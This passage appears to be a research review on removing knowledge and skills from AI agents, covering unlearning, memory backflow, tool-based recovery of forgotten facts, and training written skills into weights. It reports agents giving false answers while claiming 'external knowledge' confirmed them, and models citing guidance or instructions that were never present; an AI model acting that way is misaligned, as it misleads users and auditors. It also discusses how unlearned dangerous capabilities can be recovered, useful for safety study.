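This context-aware unlearning suits privacy, because the shop would want a model that can't recall a customer's address but can still use it when the customer types it in. It is wrong for a dangerous capability, because it trains the model to make good use of any procedure that someone supplies. Ordinary RMU would be safer there, but only because it wrecks the model's handling of the subject, and a little further training may reverse it. Other methods do much less to stop the model from using information in the prompt. After NPO, the same model still scored 0.81 when the prompt contained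 the answer.

### An agent that looks it up

An agent with a search tool can find unlearned knowledge without the user's help. Chen and colleagues tested this using an unlearning method called NPO and questions about 100 real public figures, such as where Stephen King was born. Their score measures roughly how much of the correct answer appeared in the response, so a lower score means more forgetting.

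| Version of the model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 57.7 | 58.2 |
| After unlearning, no tools | 44.6 | 28.3 |
| After unlearning, with tools | 68.6 | 86.0 |
| After unlearning and extra training, with tools | 47.5 | 33.8 |

With tools, unlearning made almost no difference to the 8B model's score, since the original 8B model scored 86.7 with the same tools. Unlearning had seemed to work much better on this model than on the smaller 4B model. The harness alone didn't explain the scores with tools, because the unlearned 4B model scored only 45.8 when Chen and colleagues ran it in the same harness with its tools switched off.

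The extra training in the last row teaches the agent not to search for information it is supposed to have forgotten. The agent attempts questions in a simulated environment with search tools, and another model grades the whole attempt. On questions about a forgotten person, a refusal scores +1, a suspicious search that finds nothing scores -0.5, and revealing the answer scores -2. On other questions, the agent is rewarded for correct answers and penalized for needless refusals, so that it doesn't just stop using its tools.

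For the 4B model, this training took another 1.97 hours and lowered the agent's score from 60.6 to 55.8 on related facts it should have kept. The training was also only partly effective when the prompt ordered the agent to search before answering. The forget score then rose from 47.5 to 59.6, compared with 89.9 without the extra training.

An agent can get a low score by giving a false answer as well as by declining to answer. When asked who wrote a collection of stories by H. P. Lovecraft, the trained agent searched, found no clear answer, and named Ramsey Campbell, adding that "external knowledge" confirmed this. The benchmark counts this false answer as successful forgetting.

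This method changes the agent's habits more than its abilities, because the agent can still search and read, and the facts are still on the web. An operator who controls the harness would do better to block the relevant sources or remove the search tool. Chen and colleagues consider a different situation, in which a company releases a model and strangers choose its tools, so the company can influence only the weights.

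### Memories that return from the weights

Removing information from one store may also fail because the information can return from the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow. Suppose the shop deletes its agent's memory of a customer's complaint, but the model was also trained on the complaint. The model may mention the complaint in a later conversation, and the harness then saves it as a new memory. Similarly, a model that has unlearned the complaint can learn it again if a developer later trains the model on records that still contain it.

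The proposed remedy removes material from the memory store before removing it from the model's weights. The system blocks and deletes the memory, along with any summaries that depend only on it. It then trains the model to respond to questions about the deleted material much as a model with random weights would. This order keeps the deleted material out of the training.

They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with 2,000 stored memories, using 100 exam questions as the material to forget:

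| What they cleared | Accuracy on the questions to forget |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% |
| Memory only | 85.7% |
| Weights only | 74.3% |
| Both | 73.0% |

Clearing only the memory left the agent nearly as accurate as before, which supports the point about the weights. But clearing both was only 1.3 points better than clearing the weights alone, and results varied by about that much from run to run. An accuracy of 73% is also far from forgetting, perhaps because a model with good general medical knowledge can answer many exam questions it hasn't seen.

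The joint method, which clears both the weights and the memory, did better on a privacy test of how well an observer can tell which questions the model trained on. A score of 0.5 means the observer can only guess. The joint method scored 0.552, compared with 0.583 for clearing only the weights and 0.621 for clearing only the memory, which is some evidence for clearing both. None of these figures measures how often a model writes a deleted memory back, so backflow remains a plausible risk of unknown size.

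### Testing the whole agent

After unlearning, Lin and colleagues also tested their models as complete agents, with a memory store and a search tool that covered a fixed set of saved web pages. Their benchmark is called AUBench. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B on the authors it was supposed to forget:

| Unlearning method | Weights alone | With memory | With memory and search |
|---|---|---|---|
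| Gradient difference | 20.9% | 22.0% | 14.5% |
| KL minimization | 16.8% | 30.1% | 36.9% |
| NPO | 21.9% | 27.5% | 18.3% |

KL minimization looked best when the researchers tested the model alone, which is the usual test. But when they tested the whole agent, it let the agent recover more of what the model was meant to forget than any other method did.

The source of the recovered answers is less clear. The KL agent used its search tool on only 0.5% of the questions, so searching can't explain the rise. Lin and colleagues describe saved pages covering all 200 authors, but also state that neither the memory nor the pages held any record of the forgotten authors. If the second statement is right, the extra context may have helped the model express what its weights still held, or only made its wording more like the reference answers.

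An agent can also seem to have forgotten a great deal because it can't use its tools properly. With the search tool but no memory, Qwen3-8B returned an empty answer to between 24.5% and 58% of the questions about authors it was supposed to forget, depending on the method. All three Llama agents recovered less about such authors with both memory and search than from the weights alone, but they also did much worse on authors they were supposed to remember.

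The experiments also used fixed prompts, while *R* is the maximum over all strategies, so the table gives a lower limit on what a determined person could recover. AUBench shows that developers have to test the whole agent, but it doesn't establish which store leaks most.

### From facts to procedures

Nearly all this evidence is about unlearning facts. The closest experiment on procedures is ToolDelete, which Xu and colleagues describe in their survey. It made a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn 20% of the tools it had been trained to use. The model's score on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score on tasks for the other tools barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.3.

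That is a cleaner result than most unlearning of facts, but the tools were easy to target because the model had learned them from labelled demonstrations. A general skill, such as finding flaws in software, isn't confined to a labelled set of examples. Xu and colleagues also rate ToolDelete's test of robustness as only partial, because it checked for traces of the old training data and not for ways to restore the ability. A model might regain the ability to use a tool just by reading its documentation.

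Procedures are probably easier to recover than facts in one respect, because a model can often work out a procedure from its parts, especially if it can experiment. It can't work out where an invented author was born. The tiger argument is therefore stronger for skills than for facts.

In another respect, procedures are harder to restore. A model that finds someone's birthplace only has to repeat it, but a model that finds a procedure must also carry it out, and agents often skip steps or fail even with good instructions. Procedures should also be recoverable from context, tools, memory and weights, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often this would succeed.

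### Choosing a method

The choice between deleting a file and unlearning depends mostly on whether the know-how was ever in the weights and whether anyone should be able to supply it again.

| Content | Better method | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Local facts, such as the $200 limit | Delete the file | Clear logs and memories |
| Private or copyrighted text from the training data | Context-aware unlearning | Delete the same text from files and memories |
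| Ordinary procedures, such as looking up an order | Neither | Revoke access if the agent mustn't do the task |
| Rare public procedures | Delete the file, if the model fails without it | Restrict search and other sources |
| Dangerous general know-how | Keep it out of training, or unlearn it if that is too late | Delete files, restrict tools and filter prompts |

A model that never trained on the shop's files didn't learn the $200 limit from them, so it has nothing to unlearn. For ordinary procedures, neither method is worth the effort, because deleting the file leaves the ability in the model and unlearning would damage too much else.

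The effect of deleting a file is hardest to judge when the procedure it describes is public but rare. An agent without web access might need the file, while an agent with web access might find the original paper, so the operator has to test the agent with the tools it will have in use.

The people with the most reason to remove dangerous general know-how often control only some of the places where an agent can find it. A business that rents a model can delete files and revoke access, but can't change the weights. A company that publishes its weights can filter the training data or apply unlearning to the model, but can't stop a stranger from adding a skill file and a search tool. Only a company that both trains the model and runs the agent can act on all of these places, and even then it can't recall a skill file that other people have already copied.

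## What happens when written skills are trained into the weights?

The shop can remove its $200 limit by deleting a file because nobody has trained a model on the shop's skills. Several research groups now deliberately train models on skills, until a model behaves as if a skill were loaded when it is not. They call this internalization. When it works, premise 5 is false, because the skill is in the weights as well as in the file.

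### Why developers want skills in the weights

*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues for training skills into the weights because a written skill takes up context at every step of a task, and a search for the right skill can return the wrong one. It adds that a model with a skill in its prompt is "executing skills, not learning them". The paper treats this as a defect, but it is the main advantage of written skills for anyone who may want to delete them later.

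Agents also leave most skills unopened. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.35 million records of real agent work and found that the agent successfully loaded a skill and then continued working in only 3.2% of them. Many of the other tasks presumably needed no skill, but internalization would give the benefit of skills to every user, including people who have never heard of skill files.

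### Copying a model that can see the file

The basic method is context distillation. A teacher model works with the skill in its context, and a student model works without it. Training adjusts the student until it acts like the teacher. The teacher and student can be the same model with different prompts.

Let *x* be the task, *h* the history so far and *s* the skill. *P* is the teacher's probability for each possible next action *a*, and *Q* is the student's. Training minimizes the divergence between them, averaged over the steps of many tasks:

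KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *x*, *h*, *s*) × ln[*P*(*a* | *x*, *h*, *s*) / *Q*(*a* | *x*, *h*)].

The sum runs over all possible actions, and *s* appears only on the teacher's side. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. (In practice the "actions" are tokens.)

Suppose a customer asks for $500. With the refund skill in view, the teacher writes to a manager with probability 0.95 and pays at once with probability 0.05. Without the skill, the student's probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70. The divergence is

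0.95 × ln(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70) ≈ 0.96.

If training raises the student's probability of writing to a manager to 0.90, the divergence falls to about 0.02. The student now usually waits for a manager, although its context contains no instruction to do so.

A simpler version records the teacher's work, deletes the skill from the records and fine-tunes the student on the rest. With enough records, this has the same optimum as the more complex version. The technique is older than skill files. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Llama 2-Chat had the model answer with a safety instruction in its prompt, then trained it on those answers without the instruction. *FailForge* (2026) applies the method to coding agents, using skills to help the teacher complete tasks it had repeatedly failed.

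A model trained to copy skill-guided behaviour can also learn the mistakes in it. In *MDSKILL*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested skills that agents had written for themselves, many of them unreliable. On simulated shopping tasks, training the plain model to copy skill-guided behaviour worked better than no distillation, but worse than the reverse, which used successes without skills to correct failures with them. Their method copies skill-guided behaviour only where it succeeded more often than plain behaviour. With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 82.8% of the shopping tasks, compared with 74.7% for the best earlier result.

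Older written skills also stopped giving the model an advantage as they were trained into its weights. A curator would see such a skill as redundant and retire it, deleting the only copy that people can read.

### Three recipes

SKILL0 and SIRI both use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Both were tested on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a request.

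SKILL0 starts training with skills in the model's context and gradually withdraws them. For the household chores it had six skill files and three stages:

1. In the first stage, the model attempts tasks with up to six files in view.
2. Every ten training steps, the system tests the model with and without skills on tasks that match each file. It drops any file that doesn't help and ranks the rest by how much they do.
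3. In the second stage, it keeps at most the three most helpful files.
4. In the last stage, the model works with none.

With *N* files and *S* stages, the limit in stage *s* is *N* × (*S* − *s*)/(*S* − 1), rounded up. Here, the limits for successive stages are 6, 3 and 0.

After this training, a 3-billion-parameter model completed 87.9% of the chores without skills, compared with 78.2% for a similar method that never used any. On WebShop the figures were 66.4% and 56.3%, and on questions that required searching they were 40.8% and 34.2%. Internalizing skills wasn't always better than keeping them, since a 7-billion-parameter model with internalized skills scored 44.4% on the search questions, while a competing method that still read its skills scored 47.1%.

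WebShop gives the clearest measure of the savings: the smaller model used about 940 tokens of context per step with skills and 490 without. Lu and colleagues report a larger saving on the chores, with 380 tokens against 2,210 for the rival that kept its skills. Part of that saving comes from a separate technique that turns the text into compressed images.

In one of their comparisons, they kept all six files in view throughout training, and removing them afterwards lowered the score by 12.3 percentage points. After training with gradual withdrawal, the score rose by 1.6 points when the skills were removed. So a developer's choice of training schedule can determine whether deleting a file still has an effect.

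In *SIRI*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write its own skills. The model first practised without any. It then summarized its successes as short skills, each with a strategy and a condition for using it, and attempted tasks with and without them. As in TrackRL, the benefit of the skills on a task, Δ, is a difference, here the average return (the total reward for an attempt) with them minus the average without them.

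In the last phase, the model learns to repeat the useful skill-guided actions without seeing the skills. The loss is

*L* = −(1/*Z*) × Σ *κ* × ln *Q*(*a* | *x*, *h*),

where *Z* is the number of tokens that count. The weight *κ* is zero if Δ isn't positive, if the token belongs to the model's reasoning rather than an action, or if the action did no better than average. Otherwise, better actions get more weight. After training, SIRI discards the whole skill bank.

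Before the last phase of training, the model succeeded on 80.5% of WebShop tasks with its skills and 71.9% without them. After that phase, it succeeded on 81.3% without them. A model trained with the same reinforcement learning but never given skills reached 72.8%. The gain over that baseline was smaller on the chores, from 90.8% to 93.0%. The main results don't include a figure for tokens saved, though a prompt without skills is shorter.

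SkillCore fine-tunes a model on records of work that agents have already done, so it needs no simulated environment. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the skills in about 45,000 records from 1 to 5 for how widely each applied. For skills rated 4 or 5, the pipeline removed the command that loaded the skill, the skill's text and the agent's remarks about it, but kept the work that followed. After checks, 10,037 edited records remained. Skills for particular systems or private information are meant to stay in files, so the default recipe adds 25 unedited records for every 100 edited ones to train the model to keep opening them.

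Liu, Ai and colleagues then withheld general skills on 348 partly finished tasks and had Claude Opus 4.8 score how well each model continued. A separate test of 228 tasks measured how often the models tried to open a skill when the task called for a specific one:

| Model and training | Change in quality without the general skill | Tried to open a skill when the task needed one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | | 50.0% |
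| Qwen3-8B, edited records only | +54.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, default mixture | +42.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, original | | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, edited records only | +16.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, default mixture | +7.3% | 65.8% |

The larger model's best result, a gain of 24.8%, came from training on twice as many edited records and no unedited ones. This recipe produced the largest improvements, but it also nearly stopped models from opening skills they still needed. The scores depend on one AI judge and one training run per model, and the test replayed old tool results instead of letting agents finish the job. SkillCore does not report token savings.

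The fall in skill use matters even to a shop that never trains a model. If its model supplier carelessly trains general skills into the weights, the next version may stop opening the shop's refund skill. The skill file would then lose most of its influence, even though it hadn't changed.

### Training with the skill still in view

Developers can move ability into the weights without removing the skill from the training records. Liu, He and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on records of household tasks it had completed with a skill. When tested without the skill, the model completed 39.4% of tasks before training, 76.3% after training on records that still contained the skill, and 83.9% after training on records with the skill removed.

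Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMaster*, found the opposite ranking. They trained two small models on records of a stronger model's work in the command line, web search and software engineering. Keeping the skill text in those records improved results by 2.15 to 4.01 points in all six comparisons, although no model saw the skills during the test. The researchers suggest that the text helps the small model connect a behaviour with the rule behind it. In the SkillCore experiments, however, keeping the text lowered the larger model's quality score by 11.7%.

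Nobody has explained these differences, but for someone who wants to remove a skill later, it matters more that both methods can work than which one works better. If a company trains its next model on logs of agents using skills, the model will probably internalize some of those skills, even if the company doesn't intend it to.

### Citing a file that isn't there

A student model fine-tuned on a teacher model's work can learn to cite guidance it can't see. The teacher may write "According to the task guidance, I need to create it" while the guidance is in its context. This happens if the developer then deletes the guidance but still trains the student on that sentence.

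Liu, He and colleagues call this context misalignment. They studied models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on household chores, shopping and visual puzzles. After fine-tuning with the skill removed, the models cited guidance that was no longer there in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. Telling the teacher not to mention the skill raised the share of its records with such references from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because it started citing that instruction.

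Their remedy, Context-Grounded Skill Internalization (CGSI), looks for the offending sentences before training. For each token in a sentence, it calculates

ln *q*(token | with the skill) − ln *q*(token | without the skill),

where *q* is the original model's probability. A sentence that cites the skill becomes much less likely once the skill is gone. A sensible plan based on the skill does too, so the detector also uses the model's internal representation of the sentence to tell them apart. The student then trains on the record without any reward for producing the flagged sentences.

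This masking cut the false references by 72.5% to 94.6% with no clear loss of performance. In the worst case, the smaller model on shopping tasks, the rate fell from 46.0% to 3.4%. When a similar amount of randomly chosen reasoning was masked instead, the rate was 49.4%. Each setting had only one training run, but the pattern held in all six. Human reviewers agreed with 255 of the 260 references they checked.

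Further reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the uncorrected models, it left 69% to 86% of the false references in place, since the reward depended only on finishing the task. Models trained with reinforcement learning from the start seem less prone to false references. When Liu, He and colleagues ran SKILL0, only 2.9% of its test runs had one.

If an agent cites a skills document it never had, an auditor may go looking for that document. Removing the false reference makes the agent's account more accurate but doesn't remove the skill's influence. In one household task, the model that still made such references went to a desk to find a lamp "according to the skills". The corrected model went to the same desk but said only that lamps are often on desks, so its explanation no longer included a clue that someone had trained a skill into it.

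*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a similar puzzle in a public model. In one run, Kimi-K3.1-Pro considered adjusting a calculation but decided that its instructions forbade it, although the task contained no such instruction. The hidden test accepted the unadjusted answer. The paper is about benchmark material leaking into training, not about skills, but an auditor who read only the task and the log would have been just as confused about where the supposed instruction came from.

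### What the file no longer controls

Suppose a developer trains the refund skill into the model that runs the shop's agent. Deleting the folder no longer removes the steps, the limit or the approvals address. If the developer lowers the limit to $100 in the file, the change has no effect unless the agent opens the file. Even then, the agent may still apply the old limit it learned in training. Liu, He and colleagues warn that a model may keep acting on remembered rules when its visible instructions differ, but they don't report this as a finding.

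After a skill is trained into the weights, an auditor can still read the original file to learn what the developer meant to teach, but the file doesn't show what the model learned. Removing the skill requires either restoring weights saved before the training or unlearning, which has side effects and can be reversed when the model relearns the skill. A business that rents the model can't do either.

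Training a skill into the weights may also keep the know-how but lose the rules. SKILL0 drops files that don't raise the success rate, and SIRI copies only actions from attempts where the skills raised the return. Waiting for a manager before issuing a refund raises neither unless the training tasks penalize unauthorized refunds, so that rule could disappear as the camera skill's consent rules did. The model could learn to issue refunds faster without learning when to stop, and then lose the file that contained the rule. This follows from how the two methods select what to keep, but nobody seems to have tested it.

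One advantage of training a rule into the weights is that the agent doesn't have to open a file to follow it, and the rule can't drop out of a summary during a long session. For a rule that should never change, such as a ban on sharing customers' card numbers, this may matter more than being able to edit it. A spending limit that changes every few months belongs in a file or, better, in the payments system.

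### How a developer might keep some control

The easiest measure is to keep a written copy of every skill trained into the weights, as a record of what the model was taught. SIRI discards its skill bank, but a developer could archive it. AutoMaster already links each trained model to its training records and to the skills that guided the teacher. Chen, Sun and colleagues use these links to find out why a model still has a weakness. The same links could show where a dangerous ability came from, but the team hasn't tested this.

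Such a record would probably understate what the model learned. In the SkillCore tests, the 8-billion-parameter model also improved on tasks for 120 skills that were absent from its final training data. The judge preferred its work to the original model's in 82.2% of those comparisons, almost the same as the 82.8% overall. Some of this may be a general improvement in how the model works, but a list of the skills taught would still leave it out.

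A developer could also exclude risky skills before training. SkillCore already sorts skills by how general they are, and a reviewer could sort them by danger at the same point. The closest evidence on whether this would work comes from *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026), which describes chess models trained on ordinary games, with every reply to check excluded from what the models learned to predict. When there were several legal replies, the one a model trained this way ranked highest was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. It still gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, so it had learned much of the skill but not all.

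The models quickly regained the missing part when Marosi and Antal restored the excluded replies to training. Better models needed less data, and the most advanced needed less than 1% of what a new model would need to reach the same level (3.1% to 7.5% including the steps needed to restart training). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text with most of the Rust programming language removed regained Rust in the same way.

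This result looks much less encouraging than the biology filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, which held up through 10,000 steps of further training. That is probably because a model can learn a lot about answering a check from the rest of a chess game, but little about rare laboratory facts from general text. Most written skills combine things a model has already partly learned, so they are probably closer to the chess case. If so, excluding a risky skill would delay the ability more than prevent it. Excluding it is still worthwhile because doing so has almost no downside.

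Going back to a saved checkpoint is a surer way to remove a skill, because the old weights contain nothing from the later training, but it also gives up every other improvement made since. A developer could instead retrain from the old checkpoint with one skill left out. AutoMaster starts every round from the same original model and trains on only 512 records, and Liu, He and colleagues needed about 1.25 hours to fine-tune their smaller model on the household tasks. Leaving out a skill would be practical at that scale, but the model could still learn much of it from related skills. With reinforcement learning, each skill also affects the attempts that the model later learns from, so the developer would have to repeat the whole run, which took about 19 hours for SKILL0 on the same tasks.

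Another option is to keep new skills as text for a while before training them into the weights. Gao, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this in *Experience Funnel*. An agent collects lessons in an editable document. A revision has to improve results on separate tasks before the system trains it into the weights, and the new weights must then pass their own test. Only two of five revisions passed in the main experiment. The model's accuracy on search questions rose from 58.1% to 61.3% without the document, and reached 62.4% with it. A person could also read each lesson before it is trained into the weights. So far the tests check only performance, so a lesson that makes an agent better at something dangerous would pass.

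LatentSkill, a method that Liu, Ai and colleagues cite, converts written skills into adapters that an operator must select and load at run time. Removing an adapter should therefore remove what it added, but nobody can read an adapter as text.

Researchers have built or used parts of most of these measures, but mainly to improve performance. A brief search found no study that trained a written skill into a model, tried to remove it and measured what was left. Shan and colleagues tested the removal of skills from files, memories and registries, not from weights. *Beyond Gain* measures whether a model can do without a written skill, which could confirm that the model has internalized the skill but not that this can be reversed. The nearest substitute is the ToolDelete experiment, which made a model unlearn some of the tools it had been trained to use.

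The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run on a small model. Researchers could train ten written skills into it, then try to remove one by unlearning and, separately, by retraining the original checkpoint on the other nine. They would compare the model's unaided scores on all ten skills before and after, and check how much further training it takes to bring the removed skill back. Until someone does this, developers should assume that they can reliably undo internalizing a skill only by returning to older weights.
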